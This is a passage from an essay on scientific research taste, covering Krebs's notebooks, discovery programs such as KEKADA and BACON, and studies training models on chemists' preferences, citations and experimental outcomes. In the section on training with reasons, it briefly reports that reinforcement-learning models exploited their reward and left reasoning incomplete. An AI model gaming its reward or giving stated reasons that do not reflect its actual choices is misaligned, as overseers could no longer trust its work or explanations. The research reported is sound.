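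Krebs had therefore spent only a few weeks searching specifically for a cycle. Two of his colleagues later wrote that the idea of a metabolic cycle was surprisingly new when he proposed it, but biochemists had been discussing a similar cycle since the 1920s. Like Darwin, he misdescribed how he reached his discovery, making a series of false starts sound like steady progress. He had explained why he cared about the problem before he solved it. In a lecture around the end of 1936, he said that the breakdown of carbohydrates was of special interest because it supplies most of the energy that keeps cells alive.

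The notebooks are also relevant to Polanyi's claim that scientists can feel a solution getting closer. Krebs apparently had such a feeling in the summer of 1936, while he was pursuing the wrong scheme. In their letters at the time, he and a junior colleague were calling his research the "big work".

### A program that chooses experiments as Krebs did

Holmes's account of the urea work was so detailed that Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon could turn it into a computer program, KEKADA. It doesn't learn from examples. It follows heuristics, or rules of thumb, that the two researchers wrote down, and a person types in the result of each experiment. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe these as the main ones:

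1. Predict the result of every experiment. If the actual result falls outside the prediction, drop everything else and investigate the surprise.
2. Try to make the surprising effect larger by changing the apparatus or conditions.
3. Test whether similar substances have the same effect, and generalise if more than three of them do.
4. If the process has several stages, look for the one that is behaving oddly.
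5. Leave out the ingredients one at a time to see which are necessary.
6. If two surprises involve the same substance, look for a mechanism that connects them.

KEKADA has 43 heuristics, and 28 of them would apply in any science. The other 15 contain knowledge of a particular field, such as biochemistry, but none is specific to a single problem. Besides the urea cycle, the program rediscovered the structure of ordinary alcohol and the fact that a changing current in one coil produces a current in another.

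Kulkarni and Simon show how the program works on a problem that Krebs took up in 1933, the breakdown of amino acids in the kidney. KEKADA has found that these acids generally react with oxygen to give ammonia and a keto acid. It predicts the same of glutamic acid, but the experiment yields less keto acid than predicted. After failing to enlarge the effect, it has the user add arsenite, which blocks certain reactions, in case a side reaction is using up the keto acid. The arsenite should not affect the amount of ammonia, but the ammonia increases along with the keto acid.

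The program now sets aside its earlier question and generates explanations for the new surprise. One is that a whole class of acids behaves this way, but aspartic acid and others turn out not to. Another is that a side reaction is consuming ammonia. To test this, the program combines glutamic acid with ammonia, which produces glutamine, a substance with no previously known role in metabolism. If a student asked why KEKADA had tried arsenite, a programmer could point to the rule responsible, which could also be applied to a different problem.

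This does not prove that Krebs used the rules. Kulkarni and Simon say that their program matches his behaviour very well, but Downes objects that scientists use notebooks to record results, procedures and remarks such as the physicist Robert Millikan's "beautiful, publish this", rather than their thoughts. Holmes also relied on interviews that Krebs gave decades later, so the reconstruction depends partly on Krebs's memory. For much of the time, Henseleit did the experiments and wrote the notes while Krebs thought about theory or worked on other projects. Downes concludes that KEKADA, which represents a single mind, cannot model how the two men made the discovery. Other sets of rules might have led to the same experiments.

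For research taste, it matters more that someone has to give KEKADA a surprise to start from. It never has to decide that urea deserves nine months of a young scientist's career. BACON, an earlier program that Simon worked on, has the same limitation. One of its rules is to consider the ratio of two quantities that rise together, and another is to consider their product when one rises as the other falls. Given each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to go round, P, which rise together, BACON tries D/P. This falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these in turn and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. Measured against the Earth, Jupiter's distance is 5.2 and its period 11.86, so D³/P² is 140.6/140.7, or almost exactly 1. Simon reports that four of fourteen college students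 also found the law when given the numbers without labels. But someone had already decided, for both the students and the program, that these two quantities were worth comparing.

The programs thus make tactical taste much more explicit than strategic taste. The two are not sharply distinct, though, because KEKADA switched to a new question after each surprise in its run. Scientists often choose their next problem this way. A rule such as "follow the surprise" can explain the choice if someone can also say what the scientist had expected.

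### What scientists forget from their own meetings

Notebooks leave out conversation, and much scientific reasoning happens aloud. For *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two of them compared biology with something outside it. Typically, a researcher puzzled by one gene would recall a similar gene in another organism and borrow an explanation or a method from it.

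When Dunbar later asked the scientists how the work had developed, they remembered their conclusions but few of the analogies that had led to them. This may be one reason why famous stories of discovery feature snakes and falling apples. A comparison with a related virus is more likely to help, but it makes a duller story, so people are less likely to repeat it.

Dunbar also found that several people often contributed to one line of reasoning. One would notice an odd result, another would suggest a parallel, and a third would see what followed. Suppose the laboratory head turned against the expert reviewers after a junior colleague compared them with a system that had failed elsewhere. A year later she might remember only that the plan had seemed slow. A recording of the meeting could supply the reason she had forgotten, which an interview with her alone would not, but it would not reveal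 any thoughts she hadn't voiced.

### One choice, two explanations

People also change their explanations to suit the occasion. For *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed 34 biochemists who studied how cells store energy in a molecule called ATP, and compared the interviews with the same scientists' papers. In the papers, the biochemists wrote as if the evidence had led to each step and hardly mentioned people, but in interviews they spoke of hunches, friendships, rivalry and luck.

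One biochemist recalled a colleague pulling him out of a seminar, in great excitement, and taking about half a minute to explain a new idea about where energy is needed in making ATP. The published version presented the idea as one that recent results from several laboratories suggested. The biochemists also tended to attribute their own views to the evidence and their opponents' mistakes to stubbornness or ambition.

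Gilbert and Mulkay advise against treating the interview as truer than the paper, because a scientist talking to a sociologist is also choosing what to tell. In this case both accounts may be partly right. The listener said he was ready to accept the idea because he already knew of a dozen or more findings that it would explain. The paper mentions findings but omits the excitement, so a reader needs both accounts to understand why he took up the idea so quickly.

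Gilbert and Mulkay go further and doubt that an analyst can ever get past such accounts to establish what happened. That seems too pessimistic where there are dated documents. A notebook can show whether a scientist had seen the evidence before he changed direction, though no interview can settle whether he changed because of the evidence or out of friendship.

### Nobel laureates on intuition

Some scientists don't offer reasons for their choices at all. In *A Nobel's Eye View of Scientific Intuition* (1994), Ference Marton, Peter Fensham and Seth Chaiklin studied what 83 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine had said about scientific intuition in discussions held between 1970 and 1986. Seventy-two of them credited intuition with part of their success, and many described it as a sense of direction. Michael Brown, who shared the 1985 prize in medicine for work on cholesterol,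 said that he and his partner knew which step to take next, but that he could not tell how they knew. Stanley Cohen, a 1986 laureate, said he had feelings about which observations were important and which were trivial, but that he was not always right.

Brown and Cohen agree with Polanyi that scientists cannot fully explain their research taste. Marton and his colleagues trace these feelings to long and varied experience of the subject, which fits Simon's view of intuition as recognition. But the laureates spoke in general terms, years after much of the work. An interviewer who took Brown through his notebooks, one experiment at a time, might have found reasons that he had forgotten or never thought worth stating, just as questions about particular babies helped the neonatal nurses name their cues.

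### The discoveries nobody celebrates

All these people were successful, and most were famous. Simon admits that his theory of discovery comes from scientists of the first rank, and that unproductive ones "haven't been much studied". Studying mainly successful scientists makes intuition look more reliable than it is. Suppose a thousand scientists each spend a year on a strong hunch, and twenty of the hunches turn out to be right. If only those twenty scientists talk about their intuition, we will hear only about correct hunches, even though 98% were wrong. The other 980 scientists might have described the same feeling. Krebs's notebooks are valuable partly because they record his failures as well as the two cycles.

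Fame also affects which stories survive. Kekulé had an audience for his dream because the benzene ring had become so important, and by then he had more reason to remember the night by the fire than duller evenings. Historians can check only the accounts of scientists who kept good records and whose families or universities saved those records. These scientists may have been unusually aware of their own methods.

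Subject to those limits, Darwin and Krebs were wrong about how they reached their answers, and Kekulé may have been. None of the three seems to have given a false reason for choosing his problem, but three cases are too few to show that scientists generally know why they choose problems. Such reasons are also hard to prove false, as Nisbett and Wilson would point out, because "it was important" is plausible whether or not it was the scientist's real reason.

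Reasons that scientists wrote down before they knew the outcome, such as Krebs's lecture on energy or Darwin's list of the research his theory would encourage, are better evidence because hindsight cannot have shaped them. The laboratory head could leave similar evidence by noting, on the day she decides, what she expects from the citation tools and why she is turning down the other two proposals. She might still be mistaken about her motives, but her student could compare the note with her next twenty decisions. He could not test an account she gives at her retirement this way, because she would have no later decisions to compare it with.

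## What a model learns from experts' judgments and from outcomes

A note written on the day of a decision would also be good training data for a model, because it pairs a choice with the reasons for it. Researchers have mostly trained models on choices or results alone. The correct answers in their data come from experts' stated preferences, from decisions people made in their work, such as accepting or citing a paper, or from experiments.

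Opinion affects publication and citation much more than it affects experimental results, though people often call all three "outcomes". Suppose the laboratory head's team builds the citation tools and counts how many relevant papers the agents find. Nobody's opinion of the project can change that number. But if the team publishes a paper about the tools, which journal accepts it and how often other papers cite it depend on what editors and other scientists think of it.

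Records of publication and citation are accumulated human judgment. They differ from one expert's preference because many people contributed and some of them knew how the work had turned out. Scientists tend to cite methods they have tried and found useful, so citations also carry some information about results. Experimental results depend partly on people too, since researchers choose which ideas to test and how to measure success, but they don't choose the score an idea receives.

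### Copying chemists' preferences

In 2023, Choung and colleagues published a model trained on the preferences of 35 chemists at Novartis. The chemists imagined they were early in a search for a drug and picked which of two molecules to follow up. The researchers kept the question vague so the chemists would answer quickly from gut feeling, and did not ask for reasons. Over several months, they collected more than 5,000 choices.

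The model is a small neural network that scores molecules and predicts choices from the difference between their scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its predictions improved from about 0.6 after 1,000 choices to more than 0.74 after 5,000. They were still improving when the data ran out.

Choung and colleagues then compared the scores with properties that chemists already calculate, such as a standard estimate of how much a molecule resembles a drug. No property had a correlation above about 0.4 with the scores, so none accounted for more than about 16% of their variation. The researchers concluded that the model had learned something the existing measures don't capture. However, they tested the properties one at a time, and the model had received many such properties as inputs, so a combination of a dozen might match the scores closely.

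The researchers could describe some of what the model had learned. Molecules with long carbon chains tended to score badly, while those with certain rings that are common in drugs scored well. They also examined four molecules that passed Novartis's written rules but that the model scored badly. One combined a very flexible structure with many different chemical features, a combination the researchers also found unattractive. They thought that explicit rules for such cases would be hard to write and would probably miss some. The model had apparently learned criteria that were not in the company's rules, although chemists could recognise them in an example.

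It is less clear whose criteria these were. In two early rounds, different chemists judged the same pairs and agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.32. In the main study, no two chemists saw the same pair, and the researchers treated all the answers as one judge's. The model may therefore have learned a blend of tastes that none of the chemists would defend. The argument that imitated taste is explicable assumes that a scientist could explain each of the model's choices, but here nobody knows which scientist to ask. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* reuses 1,000 of these answers to test whether language models share chemists' preferences, so a model can lose marks for disagreeing with one chemist's quick reaction.

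### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues had far more data, because scientists cite papers as part of their normal work. They trained a model on 720,341 matched pairs of papers. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model wrote out its reasoning, picked one paper from the pair, and received a reward if that paper had more citations.

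On 1,000 new pairs, the best model's accuracy rose from 69.7% before training to 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The researchers showed the model each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times.

Tong and colleagues call citations a "community verdict", and cite the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. One of their tests supports this description. After learning from citations, and without further training, their model identified which of two conference submissions reviewers had rated higher in 88.5% of pairs, up from 76.8% before. Researchers who cite papers and reviewers who rate them therefore seem to respond to some of the same things. The test was fairly easy, though, because it paired submissions from the top tenth with ones from the bottom tenth. The model also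 became better at predicting which papers attracted more attention in the news and on social media, so part of what it learned may be what makes a paper appealing to readers.

The researchers also built pairs in which the same computer scientist had worked on both papers. Training still improved the models' accuracy on these pairs, so the models had not simply learned to recognise famous scientists.

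The written reasoning can be easy to follow. In one example, the model compared a new algorithm for training language models with a method for generating training data. It picked the algorithm, and one reason it gave was that methods for generating data go out of date faster. The choice was correct, and a student could apply the same reason to other papers. But the reward depended only on the final answer, so the training did not ensure that the stated reason led the model to its choice.

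### Predicting the results of experiments

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model on experimental results. They took pairs of methods that researchers had compared in the same paper and described each method without its results. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method did better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests), and let it consult related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the better method 77% of the time, compared with about 51% before fine-tuning.

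The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. In this small comparison, a majority of the five picked the winner in 22 pairs (48.9%), and the model did so in 29 (64.4%). When the researchers counted only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic, the experts got 27 right.

On average, 75% of the experts agreed with their own group's majority. This is weak evidence of a shared taste, because five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. Experts often favoured a mathematically complex method that performed worse, and the model made this mistake less often. A model that copied these experts perfectly would have made it as often as they did. The experts' reasons for choosing the worse method might still have been easy to understand.

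### Editors, students and models judge the same ideas

Gong and colleagues had people and models do the same task, so their study allows a more direct comparison. They turned management articles into pitches of 120 to 150 words. One example pitch is about whether employers think less of job applicants who list video gaming on a CV than of those who list a team sport. The judges sorted 120 pitches into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. The right answer was the tier of the journal that had published the article, and each tier had 30 pitches. Management specialists on the research team had assigned the 19 journals to tiers, so the labels combine editors' decisions about articles with the team's opinions about journals.

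| Judge | Pitches in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading language models, average | 31.1% |
| Single junior researchers, average | 31.7% |
| Single experts, average | 36.2% |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority of experts | 41.6% |
| Four models fine-tuned on labels alone | 55.0–59.2% |

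The 48 experts were journal editors and members of editorial boards. Each rated eight pitches, so a typical pitch had three expert ratings. The experts tied on 31 of the 120 pitches, which did not count towards the majority score. The 174 junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch. When Gong and colleagues drew random panels of juniors as small as the expert panels, the juniors' majority accuracy fell to 36.1%. A larger group of experts might therefore have done better than 41.6%. The experts were also hardly more confident when right than when wrong.

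The experts' agreement depended on how the researchers measured it. Their kappa was 0.047, close to chance, but kappa treats a disagreement between "exceptional" and "strong" the same as one between "exceptional" and "limited". Krippendorff's alpha, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.307 on the same scale. The experts shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but placed the boundaries between tiers differently.

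Gong and colleagues found that models that wrote out a chain of thought, the reasoning text before an answer, were much less accurate than models that learned from labels alone, although chain of thought usually helps language models with mathematics. They connect this gap with Wilson and Schooler's finding that analysing a preference can make it worse, and take the gap as further evidence that the field's standard is tacit and that models learn it better from examples.

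### Does the experiment show that the standard is tacit?

The gap has other possible causes. Gong and colleagues tried only one reinforcement-learning method, and they used it on different versions of the models than the ones they fine-tuned on labels. The reward was also poorly matched to the test. It was 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 for any other, but only exact answers counted on the test.

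Suppose a model gives a pitch a 35% chance of being exceptional, 30% strong, 25% fair and 10% limited. "Exceptional" is the best answer for the test, but its expected reward is 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.44, while the expected reward for "strong" is 0.30 + 0.3 × (0.35 + 0.25) = 0.48. Training would push the model towards "strong", the worse answer. The models also did much better when their final label matched their reasoning than when it didn't, so part of the loss in performance came from labels that didn't follow the reasoning.

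Other studies suggest that the harm depends heavily on where the reasoning comes from. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own reasoning for the training pairs and kept the examples that reached the right answer. A model trained on these examples was 48.0% accurate, compared with 77.0% for one trained on labels alone. The right answers came from experiments, so the reasoning could not have distorted a tacit human standard. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was poor, since GPT-4.1 was close to guessing when it wrote it.

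*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* started from better examples and combined them with reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 71.35%, less than six points below the 77.1% from training on labels alone. Tong and colleagues' model reached 82.7% on citations with written reasoning. Citations are as much a collective human standard as journal tiers are. Tong and colleagues did not train a version on labels alone, so reasoning may have lowered their model's accuracy too, but it did not stop the model from learning.

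Journal tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a good idea may end up in a minor journal because its authors carried it out badly. The human judges rated the quality of each idea, but the researchers scored those ratings against the journal's tier. An expert who correctly rated an idea as good would therefore lose a mark if it had appeared in a minor journal.

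The fine-tuned models may also have learned which topics go with which tier. The "fair" tier includes *Leadership Quarterly*, so a model could improve its score by rating pitches about leadership as fair. Gong and colleagues saw leading models do something similar when a prompt named the journals, and excluded that prompt from their main comparison. They argue that fine-tuning taught more than surface cues, because untuned models stayed near chance even though they had probably read about journals' prestige. But the untuned models had not seen thousands of examples linking topics to the four labels. The fine-tuned management models averaged only 32% to 38% in other social sciences, so a lot of what they learned was specific to their field. A rule about topics would be easy to put into words, but it would be little help in judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

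Comparisons between two pitches give the strongest reason for doubt. GPT-4.1 picked the higher-tier pitch in 76.0% of 300 pairs before fine-tuning and in 84.3% afterwards. GPT-5.2 got 78.7% of the pairs right without fine-tuning, although it placed only 31.0% of single pitches in the right tier. Before fine-tuning, these models could tell better pitches from worse ones fairly well, but they were bad at deciding where one tier ended and the next began.

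A judge can fail the four-tier test for this reason alone. Someone who ranked all 120 pitches perfectly, but called the top half exceptional and the bottom half strong, would get only the 30 exceptional ones right, or 25%, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven leading models never rated a pitch as limited. The prompt did not include the fact that each tier held a quarter of the pitches, which would have been easy to add.

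The boundaries also change over time. A model fine-tuned on articles from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of the recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer articles. The model trained on older articles rated about 50% more pitches exceptional than it should have. Gong and colleagues think journals have become harder to get into.

Fine-tuning still removed about a third of GPT-4.1's errors on pairs, and knowledge of the boundaries doesn't obviously explain the improvement. Some of it may come from a standard that editors apply without stating it. But the experiment can't show whether such a standard is impossible to write down or whether nobody has yet tried hard enough.

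### Copying choices without the ability to discuss them

Even if experts could state most of their criteria, a model trained on their choices might not be able to. One of the chemists whom Kutchukian and colleagues studied preferred larger fragments but did not list size as a reason. A model trained to copy this chemist's choices would learn the same preference, but not the chemist's ability to talk about a decision.

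That ability matters even when a chemist's first explanation is wrong. *The Chemical Imitation Game* argues that experienced chemists use causal reasoning that training data only partly capture. They ask whether they can make a molecule cheaply, whether the body will process it safely, and whether it is new enough to patent. A chemist can reconsider a molecule if a colleague finds a cheaper way to make it. The network that learned from the Novartis chemists cannot, because its score depends only on the molecule's structure.

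A language model is more flexible because it reads text. If the laboratory head's student rewrites the proposal for expert reviewers so that each search takes an hour instead of a week, the model's prediction may change. The model could also write a sensible paragraph about why speed matters. But training on picks alone does nothing to connect that explanation to the causes of the model's choice.

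Engineers could also train a model on reasons, but they would need a source for them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* used two. It had GPT-5 explain its predictions for 2,125 pairs of ideas and kept the 1,369 explanations that came with a correct prediction. For another 170 pairs, it took explanations from papers that had compared the two ideas, written by people who already knew which idea had done better. Neither source records why a scientist expected one idea to do better. The paper used these examples to teach a style of scientific argument, partly because models trained by reinforcement learning alone had exploited the reward and left their reasoning incomplete.

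Wen and colleagues had each expert write a rationale with each prediction. The experts' majority view was wrong about half the time, so a model trained on these rationales would learn to argue persuasively for many losing ideas.

Even good judges could sincerely give misleading reasons for their choices. The Novartis chemists in the earlier study reported using many more types of property than the programs needed to predict their choices. A model trained on both their choices and their questionnaires might learn to choose by size and to explain itself with a long list of properties. It would then reproduce both the chemists' taste and their mistakes about how they choose. Training on reasons makes a model more explicable only if the reasons fit the choices. Someone would have to check that first, for example by testing whether a colleague could predict the head's decisions from her notes.

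The first argument therefore holds for models trained only on choices, because their data contain no reasons. But models trained only on experimental results have the same limitation. Engineers can also make the model easier to interpret. In *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*, Nahal, Heinonen and Kabeshov propose breaking chemists' preferences into separate components, so that a person can see what contributes to each preference.

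### Features that scientists have no word for

An experiment can succeed for a reason nobody has noticed, so a model trained on results might come to rely on a feature that scientists have no word for. Some game-playing networks have likewise developed concepts unfamiliar to expert players. Training a model to imitate experts' judgments seems to prevent it from learning such features, because experts can respond only to what they perceive in some way.

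Wen and colleagues looked for the features behind their system's predictions. They had a language model compare ideas the system preferred with ideas it didn't and describe the difference in a sentence, such as that the preferred ideas used more advanced mathematics. This produced 289 usable descriptions. On average, the system was 81.3% accurate on pairs where the winning idea had the described feature and 68.5% accurate on pairs where it did not. The system therefore tended to favour ideas with these features, but usually picked the winner even when the winner lacked the feature.

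None of the features the researchers tested explains the system's success on its own, but this doesn't show that the system used a feature that can't be put into words. The researchers tested the features separately, and a combination of twenty ordinary ones might explain much more. Their method also could not have found a feature that can't be put into words, because every candidate began as a sentence. They call the system a black box and accept that it may rely on features unrelated to whether an idea works.

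Some of their other results suggest that much of GPT-4.1's accuracy comes from familiar knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on the same pairs raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%. If a simple hidden pattern in the descriptions had revealed the winner, GPT-3.5 could probably have learned it too. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 also did better with summaries of whole papers than with only abstracts, so it benefited from details that a human researcher could read. A model that starts from human writing has less need to invent its own concepts than one that learns a game from scratch, though it may still combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways.

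Imitation gives less protection than it seems to, because a model may match the expert's choices by relying on something other than her criteria. Suppose a pattern in the wording of proposals, one that no one has a name for, agrees with 38 of the head's last 40 picks. A model that relied entirely on this pattern would differ from her only twice, so training would do little to teach it what she was looking for. It might then make strange choices among proposals written in a different style.

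Choung and colleagues saw something like this when they used another program to design molecules that their model would score highly. The designs looked reasonable at first. But when the program pushed the scores beyond the range the model had learned from, it began to produce odd molecules, some chemically invalid. The chemists' choices had constrained the model's scores only for molecules like the ones they had judged.

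Models that learn from the same labels can rely on different details. Gong and colleagues shortened the management pitches to between 40 and 60 words and retested two of their fine-tuned models. GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model apparently depended much more on details that the short versions left out.

Experts' choices may also depend on features that the experts can't name, as chick sexers' judgments did. A model trained to copy those choices will learn those features too. But if a researcher finds such a feature in a model trained on the head's picks, he can show her examples and ask whether she recognises it. If he finds one in a model trained on experimental results, he may have no expert to ask. He could instead test pairs of projects that differ in that feature and little else, and see which succeed.

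## Ways to explain a learned taste: fitted rules, self-reports and inspection

Researchers can try to explain a model's choices by fitting a simple rule to them, prompting the model to explain them, or changing something inside the model and seeing how its choices change. They can also fit a rule to a scientist's choices and ask for her reasons, but they can't alter her brain to check an explanation. None of these methods depends on where the training labels came from, so they apply to models trained on outcomes as well as models trained to imitate experts.

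### Writing a researcher's taste as a formula

As a formula, the rule that Fan and colleagues use to compare two proposals, A and B, is:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + Σ αᵣ(aᵣ(A) − aᵣ(B))

Each of x₁ to x₆ is A's score on one of the six criteria minus B's, where scores run from 0 to 3, and w₁ to w₆ are the fitted weights. For each conditional rule r, aᵣ measures whether the rule applies to a proposal and αᵣ is how much the rule counts. A positive total favours A.

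Suppose the laboratory head's formula gives importance a weight of 0.5 and novelty a weight of 0.2. The plan for expert reviewers scores one point higher than the citation tools on importance and two points lower on novelty, so it leads by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. But the formula also subtracts 0.4 from any plan that needs an expert's time for every search. This puts the reviewers 0.3 behind, so the formula predicts that she will choose the citation tools. A student could follow this calculation and repeat it for a new proposal.

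Fifteen comparisons are too few to estimate all of this from scratch, so Fan and colleagues start from a population formula, the same for everyone, and adjust its weights to fit the researcher. They add a personal rule only if it applies to at least five of the fifteen comparisons, corrects at least one wrong prediction and makes no correct prediction wrong. They tested the fitted formulas and rules on ten further pairs from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right with the proposals in either order, and pairs counted for more when the researcher was more confident.

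| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, shown the researcher's 15 comparisons | 0.479 |
| Best alternative method | 0.642 |
| Population formula alone | 0.680 |
| Population formula with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Population formula with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The personal part of the formula added very little. Its gain of 0.013 amounts to about one of the 70 test pairs, and even the lead over the best alternative amounts to fewer than four. The low score for GPT-5.5 is also partly due to the scoring. Swapping the proposals only reverses the sign of U, so a formula that chose at random would be right in both orders half the time, while a language model that chose at random separately in each order would be right in both only a quarter of the time.

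Personal adjustments helped more when a weaker language model scored the proposals. Adjusting the population formula to the fifteen comparisons then raised its result from 0.538 to 0.613. Personal adjustments also matter when researchers disagree. Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on five of the ten test pairs they shared, so a single formula had to be wrong about one of them each time. The personal formulas were right about both on three of those five pairs. Across all ten pairs, correct predictions rose from four to eight for one researcher but fell from seven to six for the other.

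Fan and colleagues fitted the population formula to the majority picks of three language models, not to the seven researchers' choices. Each model picked the better of two proposals after seeing the finished papers, later citations and other scientists' reactions. A standard based partly on outcomes therefore predicted the seven researchers' preferences almost as well as formulas adjusted to each of them, and it is just as easy to read.

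The language model that scores the criteria follows instructions in ordinary English. It first gave the proposal *Quantum Hamiltonian Descent* 0 for parsimony because the proposal had many components. The reference score, which also took the finished paper into account, was 2. Fan and colleagues' system had learned from similar mistakes that a method with several components can still be parsimonious if they all support one central mechanism. With this advice and other revisions, the model raised the score to 1. A lab head might give a student the same advice, so at least some of what goes into judging parsimony can be put into words.

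If important proposals also tend to be deep, a formula may give weight to depth even if the researcher cares only about importance. The student could check by finding proposals that are important but shallow.

### Formulas derived from outcomes, and what they cost

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, wrote an explicit formula for the value of published papers. To set its weights, they trained statistical models on 998 quantum physics papers to predict each paper's citation score from the six other dimensions, then did the same for the prestige of its journal. They gave larger weights to dimensions that contributed more to the predictions. The last column of the table shows the scores, out of 100, of a 1998 paper about cooling trapped atoms.

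| Dimension | Weight | Example paper |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 29.5% | 51.6 |
| Journal prestige | 15.3% | 57.6 |
| New combinations of concepts | 12.9% | 44.5 |
| Breadth of references | 11.8% | 35.3 |
| Difference in content from earlier work | 11.6% | 34.4 |
| Size and international spread of the team | 10.1% | 13.8 |
| Disruption of existing literature | 8.9% | 79.2 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 46.4. Anyone can see how the paper got this total and what would change it. If the team had been large and international enough to score 60 for this instead of 13.8, the total would have risen by nearly five points without any change to the physics. The formula is completely explicit, but few scientists would accept it as a description of good taste.

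It is also no use for choosing projects, because more than half of the weight depends on citations, the journal and the paper's effect on later literature, none of which exist when the laboratory head decides. Gao and colleagues also weighted each measure by how well it helped to predict citations, regardless of whether it predicted more or fewer. Disruption would therefore have earned a positive weight even if disruptive papers had drawn fewer citations.

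An explicit formula may be less accurate than the model it replaces. One of Gao and colleagues' statistical models, a random forest that averages 100 decision trees, accounted for 74% of the variation in citation scores and 17% of the variation in journal prestige. The simple weighted sum could account for less. The 74% also overstates the random forest's accuracy, because the measure of disruption includes a count of certain citations.

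Researchers could measure how much accuracy is lost by using an explicit formula if they fitted the formula and an unrestricted network to the same choices, then compared their accuracy on new ones. Fan and colleagues' study comes fairly close to this comparison, and their formula beat methods that learned less readable models of each researcher. But flexible methods need more than fifteen examples before their flexibility helps. With thousands of examples, the unrestricted network would probably win. Gong, Li and Zhou's fine-tuned models did far better than language models that followed written criteria, although nobody had fitted those criteria to the publication record.

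### Finding criteria that nobody had named

Fan and colleagues chose their six criteria in advance, so their formula could not reveal any others. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way to find criteria nobody has thought of. They studied American judges who decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Judges are supposed to base this decision on the risk the defendant poses, but a network that saw only the defendant's police photograph could predict a good deal of what they decided. Jailing rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of its predictions, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

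Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists already study explained just 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan found out what else it was responding to as follows:

1. They used a program to alter a photograph so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell as much as possible while the face otherwise stayed much the same.
2. They showed people pairs of altered faces and paid them to guess which one the network rated more likely to go to jail. With feedback, accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%.
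3. They asked these people to describe the difference. Many named the same feature, which was how well groomed the person looked.
4. They had other people rate real photographs for grooming, and the ratings did correlate with the network's predictions.
5. They repeated the process with grooming held constant, and people named a second feature, a wide or heavy face.

Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often, with respective gaps of 5.5 and 7 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for each trait. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern. Ludwig and Mullainathan had outside participants study the pictures because researchers who do this may see their own ideas in them, as people do with inkblots.

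Judges may respond to something correlated with grooming, so these results don't prove that grooming itself affects them. But in a further experiment, people acting as judges were more likely to jail someone when the researchers had altered the person's photograph to look less groomed or less heavy-faced.

The same approach might work for research taste. A team could train a model on a funding panel's decisions, have a program rewrite proposals slightly until the predicted decision changed, and ask scientists what differed between the two versions. They could also start with a model trained on citations or experimental results, because the method requires only predictions and a way to alter the inputs. This would help with features that scientists have no word for, since people often find a word once they see two examples that differ mainly in that feature.

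Naming a criterion may also show that it is a bad one. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are mistaken to respond to defendants' faces. A funding panel might discover that it prefers proposals with confident opening sentences. Its choices would be easier to explain, but applicants would have less reason to respect them.

Materials scientists have used a model to recover a rule of thumb they already knew. Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery*, studied compounds in which some of the atoms form a flat square grid. A few of these compounds are topological semimetals, which have unusual electronic properties. Some of the researchers had earlier found that they could often identify these semimetals by dividing the distance between neighbouring atoms in the grid by the distance to the nearest atom outside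 it. A ratio below about 0.96 suggests a topological semimetal, but the rule is unreliable when the ratio is close to 1.

Liu and colleagues described 879 compounds by 12 features, and experts labelled each one as a topological semimetal or not. The researchers trained a statistical model to find which pairs of features matter together. It recovered the experts' ratio without being given it, along with four new combinations. Three of these pointed to hypervalency, a type of bonding in which more than two atoms share electrons. Chemists knew that such bonds could occur in these compounds but had not connected them with topological semimetals. One of the new combinations multiplies an atom's size by its attraction for electrons, so a chemist can calculate it for any element. The new measures also flagged several dozen compounds that the experts had labelled wrongly.

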